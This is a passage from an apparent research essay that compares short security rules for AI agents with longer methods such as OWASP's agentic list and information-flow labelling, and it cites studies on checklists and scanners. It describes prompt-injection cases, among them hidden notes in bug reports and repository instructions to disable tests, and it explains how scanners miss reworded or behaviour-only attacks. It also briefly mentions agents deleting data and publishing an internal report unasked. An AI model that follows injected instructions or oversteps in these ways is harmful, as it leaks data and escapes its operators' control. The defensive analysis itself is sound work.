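A model could take over some of the work that makes STRIDE slow. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. Today's models are far better, but sorting threats already described is different from finding them. Sensitivity to the wording of a request may persist longer as models improve. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that small changes in wording, spacing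 or line breaks could affect how models classified threats. Two reviewers could then get different answers about the same system without knowing why.

The effect on the person's confidence matters as much as the model's accuracy. Andročec describes an earlier experiment by Perry and others in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment measured false assurance directly, though for writing code rather than reviewing it.

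*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to reviewing. Participants judge a list of threats, half of them bogus, using a data flow diagram, a language model's advice, both or neither. The researchers expect people who trust the model's first answer to accept more of the bogus threats. They tried the design on 41 students before planning a full experiment with professionals.

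### What applies to rules for agents

The most important result for threat heuristics is the effect of just asking people to look for security problems. Learning the trifecta gets a developer to think about what an attacker could do with an agent's tools, but the same developer might find many of the same problems if asked to look for them. Comparing people who use the trifecta with people who received no instruction would mistake the gain from being asked for an effect of the trifecta. A fair test has to compare trifecta users with people who were only asked to look for problems.

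A rule for agents may well add more than the checklist did in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Many programmers already know that MD5 is weak, so a reminder to think about security is enough for them to recall it. Fewer may know that a web page can contain instructions that an agent might follow, and a reminder wouldn't help someone who has never heard of that attack. They could learn about it from the rule, but after that they may gain little from applying the rule again.

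The effect of a reminder may also fade with repetition. Braz and colleagues' participants reviewed only one piece of code, and they knew they were in an experiment. Anthropic's testers, who had to approve or block one command after another, became less likely to block a dangerous one as the session went on. A team that answers the same three questions about every new agent could well become less attentive in the same way.

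Reviewing an agent differs from these tasks because the evidence can lie outside the material under review. Braz and colleagues' participants had all the relevant code on one page, and the STRIDE students had full documentation. At PocketOS, studying the design more closely would not have revealed what the stray token could do.

The experiments also measured whether people found problems, not whether anyone fixed them, so they could underestimate short rules. A developer who removes an agent's only way of sending data out has prevented data theft, even if they couldn't list the attacks that would have used it. On the other hand, the experiments can't show how much confidence people gain when a system passes a check, because STRIDE and the code-review checklist don't produce a pass, as both rules for agents do.

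### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to use the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two. The closest studies covered other questions. For *EvoRiskBench* (2026), 20 people with backgrounds in AI and security sorted 11 agent-security scenarios into a new set of risk categories. The exercise tested whether they could apply the categories consistently, not whether the categories helped them find more risks. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people compared two interfaces for giving agents permissions. Li and colleagues studied users of compromised agents, not reviewers of their designs.

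The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would randomly assign developers to four groups, all with the same time and the same introduction to how agents work:

- a general review, with no mention of security
- a request to look for security problems
- the same request plus the lethal trifecta
- the same request plus the Rule of Two

Every reviewer would examine several working agents with known weaknesses, along with the agents' settings and accounts. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) does this for ordinary software, comparing two threat modeling methods on deliberately vulnerable applications. Some agents should be open to data theft, and others should pass the trifecta test but be able to make a fraudulent payment or delete live files by mistake. A few should be well protected so the experiment also measures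 false alarms.

Researchers testing a threat heuristic would have to report separately how reviewers perform when it is right and when it is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) offers a model, since it examines how analysts perform both on emails that an AI assistant classified correctly and on those it got wrong. A heuristic could improve reviewers' average results while making them worse at spotting the dangerous agents it passes, which are the crucial cases.

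Besides measuring recall and precision, researchers should ask reviewers to estimate what share of the weaknesses they found and to say whether they would approve the agent. A rule could improve the review and still increase false assurance. For example, if it raised actual recall from 40% to 50% but raised the reviewers' own estimate from 50% to 80%, they would overestimate their recall by 30 points instead of 10. After the review, each reviewer should change the agent's design, and the researchers should attack the changed version.

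Such an experiment would need many more people than Braz and colleagues had. Suppose 54% of reviewers find a given weakness after the plain request, as in their study. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual level of significance, each group would need roughly:

- 90 reviewers if the rule raises detection to 74%
- 380 reviewers if the rule raises detection to 64%

Having each person review several agents would reduce these numbers. The comparison with the plain request would matter most. If the groups given a rule found no more problems than the group given the plain request, companies could get the same benefit from that one-sentence request, without labeling any agent safe. If the groups given a rule found more data theft but fewer destructive actions, a company could keep the rule for data theft and add a separate question about destructive actions.

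## How a short list decides what gets audited

A company that audits its agents with a rule about data theft will mostly find ways to steal data. After a few audits, it may conclude that data theft is the main thing that goes wrong with agents. That can happen in five steps:

1. Someone writes a short list of harms.
2. Reviewers look for those harms.
3. Developers build tools to detect them.
4. Reports count what the reviewers and tools have found.
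5. Other harms look rare, so the next person to write a list leaves them out.

Suppose a company's agents have 100 weaknesses that allow data theft and 100 that allow destructive actions. Reviewers find 60% of the kind they are looking for and 10% of the other kind:

- actual share that allow data theft = 100 / 200 = 50%
- share in the report = 60 / (60 + 10) ≈ 86%

These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have traced the whole process for AI agents. Some steps have good evidence behind them, mostly from older fields, but others have very little.

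### Branches that nobody missed

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when large parts of such a diagram are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes how they showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures each cause accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a category called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed.

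If people had noticed the gap, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
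| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The "correct" shares come from the people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. With the starting system, ignition and mischief removed, the share that participants moved to "other" was:

- students: (14.0 − 7.8) / (46.8 − 7.8) ≈ 16%
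- mechanics: (21.5 − 6.0) / (44.1 − 6.0) ≈ 41%

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. By this measure, however, the mechanics did much better than laypeople, although the groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

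The students gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The most worrying result for anyone who relies on a short list came from a second study, in which people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

Everyone had instructions saying that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, so a disclaimer isn't enough to prevent the error. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* compared three explanations for it. The main reason was that people didn't think of the missing causes. Uncertainty about which category a cause belonged in added to the problem, but trust in the tree's designer to have included everything important did not explain it.

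Meta's post on the Rule of Two has a similar disclaimer about what the rule leaves out. The short form of the rule also lacks an "all other problems" category, so reviewers have no place to record a harm it doesn't cover. If reviewers have trouble thinking of missing causes, it might help to have them write down what could go wrong before they look at the rule. But guessing why cars fail is quite different from examining an agent's tools and accounts, so the effect may not be the same size.

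### Fraud checklists and lower risk ratings

Financial auditors have long used lists of warning signs of fraud, called "red flags". Pincus (1989) asked two groups of auditors to judge the risk of fraud in a company, and gave only one group a red-flag questionnaire. That group considered a wider and more consistent range of signs. When the company was honest, the two groups gave similar ratings. But when there was fraud, the group with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than the group without it.

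Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found the same pattern with 69 auditors and a real fraud case from the US securities regulator. Auditors who used a standard checklist, organized by the risk categories in the auditing standard of the time, rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors without one. Because every participant saw a fraudulent company, this experiment alone can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at recognizing fraud or just less suspicious of every company. The similar ratings for Pincus's honest company make it more likely that the checklist made them worse at recognizing fraud.

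A checklist could lower the ratings by diluting the evidence. People tend to react less to a strong warning sign when they see it alongside many irrelevant details. In another experiment, this effect was stronger among auditors who used a decision aid than among those who didn't, even when the risk of fraud was high. A long checklist produces many reassuring answers because even a fraudulent company looks normal in most respects.

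The lethal trifecta has only three items, and an agent passes if it lacks any one of them. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can pay out money therefore passes if it has no access to private data. The code-review checklists in Braz and colleagues' experiment added no measurable benefit, whereas the fraud checklists seem to have made experts' judgments worse.

To test the next stage of the work, Asare and Wright gave some auditors a standard audit program, which is a ready-made list of procedures, and had others design their own. Auditors with the standard program produced less effective plans for detecting the fraud, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing than the others to consult a fraud specialist.

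Auditors who rated the risk higher didn't produce better procedures either, but they were more likely to want a specialist's help. This suggests that even where a threat heuristic is a poor guide to what to do, a team could use it to decide when to call in a specialist instead of applying the usual remedy. The team would still need another way to identify dangerous agents that the heuristic doesn't flag.

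### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

A security standard is much longer than a rule of thumb, but organizations often use it as a checklist. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens and colleagues (2020) audited three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They identified 148 security issues of varying severity that would remain even if an organization followed the standards to the letter.

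Experts from organizations that used the standards then assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed that 36 were present in their own organizations and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere:

- confirmed or plausible = (36 + 10) / 49 ≈ 94%

That strongly supports the issues the experts saw, but it doesn't establish how many of the other 99 were real. The study also didn't compare compliant organizations with others, so it doesn't show that the standards are useless. An organization may be much safer with a standard than without one and still have dozens of problems that its auditors will never ask about.

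Stevens and colleagues also had trouble reporting their findings, because there was no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can usually contact its maker, who can release a fix, but a gap in a list can persist for years if nobody is responsible for closing it. Willison corrected his view of the Rule of Two and Meta changed a label in its diagram, so these rules have been easier to revise than a formal standard. But revising the original doesn't change the copies in other companies' policies and tools.

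### What the scanners can detect

Software for checking agents inherits the limits of the threat lists and attack reports it is based on. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) defines 38 categories of threat to systems that use MCP and compares five security tools against them. Two filter or monitor an agent's traffic while it works, two mainly examine servers beforehand, and MCP-Scan does some of both.

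| Tool | Categories covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | 4 | command injection, resource exhaustion |
| MCP-Scan | 4 | poisoned tool descriptions, tools that change after approval |
| Akto | 4 | exposed files, data theft through tool output |
| Promptfoo | 3 | privilege escalation, data theft through tool output |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 2 | command injection, sandbox escape |

Shen and colleagues write that the five tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, but their lists for each tool include only ten different categories. A company that bought all five would therefore cover between 26% and 47% of the taxonomy. Three tools cover some form of leak through an agent's output, while only one covers attacks that exhaust resources or run up costs.

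None of the five covers indirect prompt injection, the attack that both the trifecta and the Rule of Two are mainly about, and none covers approval fatigue or missing activity logs. Toolmakers are therefore guided partly by what software can recognize, such as suspicious wording in a tool's description, and not only by the best-known rules. The comparison counts categories without weighing how common or serious they are, and a tool may perform badly even in a category it covers.

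A test of one scanner shows how large that second problem can be. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, took 31 real MCP servers and wrote malicious changes for them, imitating an attacker who has tampered with a package. They then ran Cisco's MCP scanner, which reads the tool descriptions before an agent uses them. Of 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, the scanner flagged 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions:

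- attacks flagged = 0.159 × 731 ≈ 116
- false alarms = 0.163 × 1,140 ≈ 186
- precision = 116 / (116 + 186) ≈ 38%
- share of attacks among all sessions = 731 / 1,871 ≈ 39%

A flag therefore gave no information about whether an attack had occurred. Some of the "false alarms" were arguably justified, because King and colleagues had tampered with those servers even though the attack did not take effect. They also ran the scanner with only its pattern rules and turned off its optional language-model analysis, which might have done better.

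The scanner missed attacks for two reasons. Its rules match exact phrases from published examples, such as a statement that a tool "will not work unless" the agent does something else first, but King and colleagues had used different wording with the same meaning. The more fundamental reason is that 52 of their 82 malicious changes altered what a server did without changing its description. One kind made a server secretly copy the requests it received. A better phrase list could not catch such a change, because the text the scanner reads stays the same.

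The scanner was also irrelevant to 51% of the full collection of 4,047 sessions. In those, the attack came through a file, a web page, the agent's memory or the user's own request, so there was no MCP server to scan. A report that listed only the scanner's results would omit these attacks, and a reader could easily mistake their absence for a sign of safety.

King and colleagues also tried Falco, a widely used tool that watches programs as they run. Its standard rules treat starting a command shell, reading certain system files or creating hidden temporary files as suspicious on a server. A programming agent does all three in ordinary work, so Falco flagged every session, harmless or not. A list written for one kind of system can thus be useless for another, even if every item made sense originally. Buyers face a similar problem with the trifecta, which flagged 98 of 100 agents.

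The choice of evidence also determines what a reviewer can find. King and colleagues gave ten detectors either the agent's conversation and tool descriptions or a record of the requests its programs made to the operating system. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average scores were:

| Attack | Conversation and descriptions | Operating-system record |
|---|---|---|
| Secret copying of data into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 |
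| Tampering with audit logs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Misleading references in retrieved documents | 0.91 | 0.70 |

An auditor who only reads transcripts would barely detect the first two attacks, while one who only watches the operating system would miss many instances of the third. Combining both kinds of evidence gave a score above 0.92 for all three.

The best trained detector caught 98% of the tampered-server attacks with 2.6% false alarms, but it had been trained on other examples of the same attacks. On attack families missing from its training data, its average score was 0.92. The score fell to 0.76 for a version trained and tested without most network addresses and temporary file names, so some of the original detector's success came from recognizing those details. Detectors that learn from examples can therefore have blind spots much like those of a written list.

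### What gets counted

Slovic and colleagues cite a study that compared two American newspapers with national death statistics. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease. People's estimates of how often each cause killed correlated strongly with the number of deaths the papers reported, even after accounting for the true frequencies. This doesn't show that the coverage caused the beliefs, because editors also write about what readers already fear.

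Some collections of agent attacks are obviously slanted. Willison has tagged 30 posts "lethal-trifecta", and those published between September 2025 and July 2026 include successful attacks on six named products. All six attacks stole data. His account of the Cline attack doesn't carry the tag, which is reasonable because the tag means data theft. The posts mislead only a reader who treats them as a sample of everything that goes wrong with agents.

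In August 2026, Willison himself described accidental damage by agents and prompt injection as separate problems, and said he worried more about prompt injection.

Other collections have a different emphasis. Cyera's includes many cases without an attacker, and most attacks in the *INFUSE* benchmark don't aim to steal data. In the MCP-38 taxonomy, 16 categories involve tampering, 12 involve information disclosure and 4 involve denial of service, with some categories counted more than once. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that public records favor data theft, though it does suggest that attacks on availability get less attention. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, found the same gap in the MCP Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks. They sorted its ten entries by STRIDE category, and none fell under denial of service.

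Krakauer and Schaad knew of the 38 categories but built their framework on the ten-item list because they thought developers did not need such an extensive catalogue. They may be right about what busy developers will read, but a threat omitted from the short list can then also be missing from the tools and guidance that other people build on it.

Shen and colleagues' method could also repeat past omissions. They considered every part of the MCP specification that an attacker might abuse, then removed any threat without documented evidence that someone had carried it out. The evidence came from databases of software flaws, security advisories, researchers' demonstrations and reports from MCP directories. Requiring evidence keeps out speculation, but it also excludes threats that neither researchers have tried nor victims have reported yet. These sources mainly cover attacks, and none of the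 38 categories covers an agent destroying data by mistake, although one covers excessive permissions, which would make such a mistake worse.

The evidence on bug bounties, the payments companies offer for reports of security flaws, is thinner still. If bounties paid only for data theft, researchers would have a reason to look for it and neglect other harms. The few available examples don't fit that pattern. Google listed code execution through the browser agent and data theft as known issues for Antigravity, which made reports of either ineligible for payment. Anthropic also paid nothing for the leak through Claude's fetch tool. If these decisions had any effect, they would discourage reports of data theft. Testing whether bounties affect what researchers look for would require comparing the terms of many programs with the reports they receive and reject.

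Companies' own records are no more neutral, because people decide in advance which events to log and which to call incidents. In the AI Risk Quadrant, 37% of the agents are better at logging than at preventing harm, but a log of outgoing messages won't show that an agent has changed an account balance.

### A short list that seems to work

The best counterexample is Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014. It asks organizations for five basic kinds of protection:

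- firewalls
- secure settings
- prompt security updates
- control over who has access
- protection against malicious software

According to the British government, organizations with these controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are a useful measure because they don't depend on what the list covers. A firm with a loss that none of the five controls addresses can still make a claim if its policy covers the loss, while an audit of the controls would record the same firm as a success.

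Insurance claims can also show whether people take more risks when they feel protected. Slovic and colleagues cite dams and levees, which made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so average yearly losses rose above what they were before the dams. If Cyber Essentials similarly led companies to take more risks, some of the extra losses should appear in their claims.

But careful organizations are more likely to adopt the controls. Suppose they would have made only half as many claims as other organizations in any case. The effect of the controls would then be:

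- 1 − 0.08 / 0.50 = 84%

If the controls had no effect, these organizations would have had a claim rate 92% lower than the others even without them. Differences in caution alone probably couldn't explain that gap, but differences in size might explain a good part of it, since a small shop and a large retailer face very different risks. Small British organizations can also receive insurance with their certificate, and some may not claim because they forget they have it or find the cover too limited to be worth the effort. The 92% figure is therefore encouraging evidence that the five controls help, but it is not an estimate of how much harm they prevent.

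Laboratory evidence avoids the selection problem. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) examined 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and found that the Cyber Essentials controls fully or partly protected against nearly all of them. The researchers chose the kind of attack that the scheme is meant to stop, so the result shows that the controls work for their purpose, not that they would stop a skilled attacker with a new method. Together with the insurance data, this result makes it quite likely that the scheme helps.

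A rule for agents could copy some advantages of Cyber Essentials, whose controls address common attacks that use known flaws and cheap tools against anyone who hasn't taken basic precautions. Chromium's Rule of 2 was similarly based on the browser's record of critical bugs. There is no comparable count of serious losses involving AI agents, so nobody knows whether a rule about data theft addresses most of the harm or a small part of it.

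The controls are also fairly easy to check. An assessor can see whether a computer's software is up to date. Some restrictions on agents are just as easy to verify, such as a fixed list of recipients or a database account without permission to delete. Judging whether an agent's inputs are trustworthy is much harder. A rule based on restrictions that software can enforce would leave less room for disagreement, although it would still miss any harm its writers hadn't considered.

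Finally, an independent assessor reviews the organization's answers to a questionnaire, and a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. With agents, by contrast, the person who answers the rule's three questions is often the one who built the agent or wants to use it. An outside tester could plant a harmless instruction in a document the agent reads, then check whether any test data reached an outside address. The tester could also check whether a planted instruction would make the agent delete a dummy record, but would probably do so only if the list included destructive actions.

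## Longer methods applied to the same agent

Whether a short list is too short depends on what a company would use instead, and how much work that takes. Suppose a software company runs an agent that fixes bugs in a program it publishes. The agent reads bug reports that anyone can file, searches the company's private code for the cause, edits files, runs the tests and opens a change request on the public project. Its design has eight weaknesses:

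- A bug report can make the agent copy private code into a public change request.
- A bug report can make it run a test that sends a stored password to an outside site.
- A bug report can make it insert a security flaw into the program.
- A bug report can make it rerun the tests endlessly at the company's expense.
- The agent can delete the wrong files by mistake.
- The key it uses for testing can also publish releases.
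- An outside package that the tests use can turn malicious after an update.
- A maintainer may accept a harmful change because the agent explains it convincingly.

The table shows which of these weaknesses each of four methods would point a careful reviewer to. It is only an illustration, because the weaknesses are invented and the times are guesses. A different list of weaknesses would produce different scores.

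| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | OWASP's agentic list | Data-flow analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2 per source, 1 per action |
| Assumed effort | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 day | 2 days, plus time for each new tool |
| Private code in a change request | found | found | found | found |
| Password sent by a test | found | found | found | found |
| Planted security flaw | missed | found | found | found |
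| Endless test runs | missed | missed | missed | found |
| Mistaken deletion | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Overpowered test key | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Malicious package | missed | missed | found | found |
| Convincing explanation | missed | missed | found | missed |
| Total | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The agent meets all three trifecta conditions, so it fails the test. The usual remedy is to stop the agent from sending data out. The company could open change requests in a private repository and cut the tests off from the network. The agent would then pass, but a stranger's bug report could still make it plant a security flaw.

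Under the Rule of Two, the agent needs supervision because it has [A], [B] and [C]. A supervisor might also catch a mistaken deletion, a risk the rule doesn't identify, but only if they recognize that the files matter.

### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) report that hundreds of people contributed to the list and that national cybersecurity agencies reviewed it. Their post illustrates most of the entries with an incident. The questions in the last column below are examples for the bug-fixing agent, not OWASP's wording.

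| Entry | Example in the launch post | Question for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | Can a bug report redirect it? |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | What could its editing tools destroy? |
| Identity and privilege abuse | leaked credentials | What else does the test key unlock? |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | Who can change its packages and tools? |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | What can a test do besides testing? |
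| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack | Does it keep notes from old reports? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | none | Does it act on other agents' messages? |
| Cascading failures | none | What runs automatically after a change? |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | none | Would a maintainer spot a false explanation? |
| Rogue agents | Replit | What if it ignores its instructions? |

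This breadth explains the list's high score in the illustration. None of the ten entries is named for runaway costs, though Blue41 notes that OWASP's older list for language models has one called "Unbounded Consumption". OWASP modestly and accurately describes the agentic list as "a clear starting point".

The examples also show how easily a reviewer could look in the wrong place. The post puts the GitHub exploit under supply chain vulnerabilities, but the tools in that attack were trusted and the server had no flaw. A company that checked its suppliers to prevent a similar attack would find nothing wrong. The post lists Amazon Q under tool misuse, although the attacker had planted the prompt in the product's own release. The label "rogue agents" draws attention to whether the model obeys, but Replit's main repair was to separate two databases.

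### Following the data through a run

Data-flow analysis looks at where an agent's information comes from and where it can end up. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* breaks it into three steps, which apply to the bug-fixing agent as follows:

1. Label every source as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public. A stranger's bug report is untrusted and public. The company's private code is secret and, in Microsoft's scheme, trusted.
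2. Carry the labels through the run. Whatever the agent produces gets the most restrictive labels of everything that went into it. Once the agent has read both the report and the private code, everything it writes is untrusted and secret.
3. Check the labels before each action. Ordinary software compares them with the labels the action accepts, then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

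The model can't change the labels, so the check works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) follows these steps through an attack on a very similar agent. A stranger files a bug report with a hidden note. In it, the stranger claims that a maintainer has approved access to the project's secrets and tells the agent to post them as a comment. When the agent reads the report, its context becomes untrusted. The software still lets it open the file of secrets, which makes its context secret as well. The software then blocks the agent from posting the comment because only public information may go there. If the stranger had told the agent to overwrite a file instead, the software would have blocked that too, because the context was untrusted.

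A secrecy label can also list who may read something. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex's agent reads confidential sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. A reply based on both emails gets the readers they have in common:

- {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. Marco is only curious, not an attacker, so the labels have prevented an accidental leak.

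### The trifecta as one forbidden flow

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. An agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It may send data if the decision is free of untrusted influence or if every recipient is allowed to read the data. For the bug-fixing agent, these policies give the following results:

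| What the agent has read | Publish a change request | Edit a company file |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | allow | allow |
| Trusted and secret | allow | allow |
| Untrusted and public | allow | refuse |
| Untrusted and secret | refuse | refuse |

The lethal trifecta describes one of the three forbidden flows in this table, the publishing refused in the last row. The other two are file edits, which are refused under the two-condition test for harmful changes that the trifecta leaves out.

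The policies allow an agent with trusted inputs to publish secrets because its user may have asked it to. A company could add a fourth refusal that stops the agent from publishing secret data without a person's approval. This would cover cases like Claude's attempt to put an internal report on a public site after an upload failed, if the report was labeled correctly.

Unfortunately, the policies in the table also block the agent's job, which is to edit files in response to strangers' reports. A maintainer could read the report and declare it trustworthy, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. In their example, an email contains ten things to do, and endorsing the email takes one decision, while approving each action takes ten. But a maintainer who endorses the report without noticing the hidden note also approves everything that follows from the note.

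The company could also let the agent edit only a scratch copy, and treat merging the changes into the real program as the consequential action. The agent stays useful, and security then depends on whoever or whatever approves the merge.

### CaMeL, FIDES and the Agent Framework

Software can enforce these labels while an agent works. Two well-known systems, CaMeL and FIDES, build on an idea that Willison published in 2023, two years before the lethal trifecta. One model plans the work and calls the tools, while a second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text. The planner handles that text only through variables, so it can pass the text along without ever seeing it.

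In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. An injected instruction therefore can't add a step, but the agent also can't choose its next step based on why a test failed. FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner read a variable's contents if necessary. The planner's context then becomes untrusted, and the software restricts what the planner may do. The planner can also ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, because a yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

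Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
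|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks failed, as intended, because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file it had no reason to trust. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks to 68%.

The test favored FIDES on security. The researchers labeled a kind of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through data wrongly labeled as trusted. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will place their instructions.

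*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures for CaMeL, from a comparison of 13 defenses on four benchmarks. The comparison used GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the other three.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, undefended → CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack, undefended → CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.2% | 86.0% → 42.5% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 0.2% | 68.3% → 0.0% |
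| ASB | 46.8% → 19.0% | 77.8% → 44.8% |
| DTap | 38.7% → 28.4% | 80.7% → 68.7% |

AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended and require the agent to revise its plan as it learns more, which CaMeL does not allow. CaMeL's near-perfect security there means little because it completed none of the tasks. On DTap, CaMeL kept most of the agent's usefulness but stopped only about a quarter of the attacks. Its guarantee covers only the flows that the policies forbid, so many of the successful attacks may have used permitted actions. Bug fixing resembles the AgentDyn tasks more than the AgentDojo ones, since each test result affects what to try next.

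Du and colleagues developed RATION themselves, so their results for rival systems may not show those systems at their best. RATION sets limits based on the user's request and records of similar tasks, including how many actions an agent normally takes. On AgentDyn, it cut successful attacks to 1.4% and still completed 63.3% of the tasks. Counting actions also catches harm that labels can miss, such as repeatedly restarting a permitted service until nobody can use it. But RATION learned its limits from other tasks in the same benchmarks, so it might do worse on work unlike anything in its records.

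Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates make label-based defenses look worse than they are, because the usual comparison is between an undefended agent that may do anything and a defended one that gets no human help. They propose also counting how often an agent needs human approval. They told the planner about the labels and policies so it could avoid unnecessary conflicts, which cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. This is a considerable benefit for a company that would otherwise ask a person about every consequential action.

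Microsoft has added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers label the data sources and state which labels each tool accepts. By default, the software hides untrusted text from the main model. Developers can also run it without blocking anything, to see what it would have stopped. Another setting turns each blocked action into a request for human approval, so security again depends on that approval, with the weaknesses seen in Yan's experiment.

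### How the longer methods fail

Label-based systems make decisions based on labels, so a wrong label leads to a wrong decision. Microsoft and GitHub label everything from a private repository as trusted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a coding agent that finds malicious instructions in a private repository to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. Under Microsoft's labels, the context would still count as trusted, so a policy against untrusted influence would not stop the agent from following the instructions. OpenAI's solution is a repository policy that blocks unsafe changes regardless of what the agent has read.

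Forgotten labels are dangerous too. In May 2026, Microsoft's framework treated data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft now documents the default as untrusted and public, and says that an unlabeled tool therefore "fails closed rather than open". That is true for untrusted instructions but not for secrets. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads customer records, the framework will treat those records as public and let the agent publish them.

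Labeling each tool correctly may still not be enough. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tool can keep data from an earlier call and return it in a reply that CaMeL labels as public.

Microsoft's experimental gateway adds labels to MCP servers that lack them, but for each new tool someone has to describe the output, write a function that carries its labels, and choose or write a policy. An agent with 20 tools needs 60 pieces of configuration. Blue41 objects that such policies work only for risks that somebody foresaw, and that a code change can open a flow nobody modeled. Blue41 sells the alternative, monitoring agents while they run, but the objection is sound. A short rule has the same weakness, though reapplying it after a change takes minutes.

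Labels can also spread until they block nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call it label creep. They simulated teams of agents on thousands of invented tasks and measured how many tool calls ran under a "sensitive" label. Limiting sensitive tools to a few agents and dividing the work among more agents both reduced the spread. But adding agents also adds connections to monitor. If every agent is connected to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design alone can't prevent label creep. That conclusion is partly built into their simulation, which never allowed anyone to remove a label, but the results still show why companies need a safe way to remove labels.

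A developer whose agent keeps stopping will be tempted to relax the policies. Speed is another reason to relax them, since *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind can slow agents down substantially.

A different problem with lists like OWASP's is that people can fill them in without thinking. A reviewer can write "tests run in a sandbox" next to "unexpected code execution" for forty agents in a row without checking any of the sandboxes. The automotive company's STRIDE review had vague entries, and the fraud checklists gave false reassurance, but nobody appears to have tested whether OWASP's list has the same problems. A reviewer who has answered all ten questions will probably feel more certain than one who has answered three, whether or not the answers are good.

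### MAESTRO and OpenAI's guide

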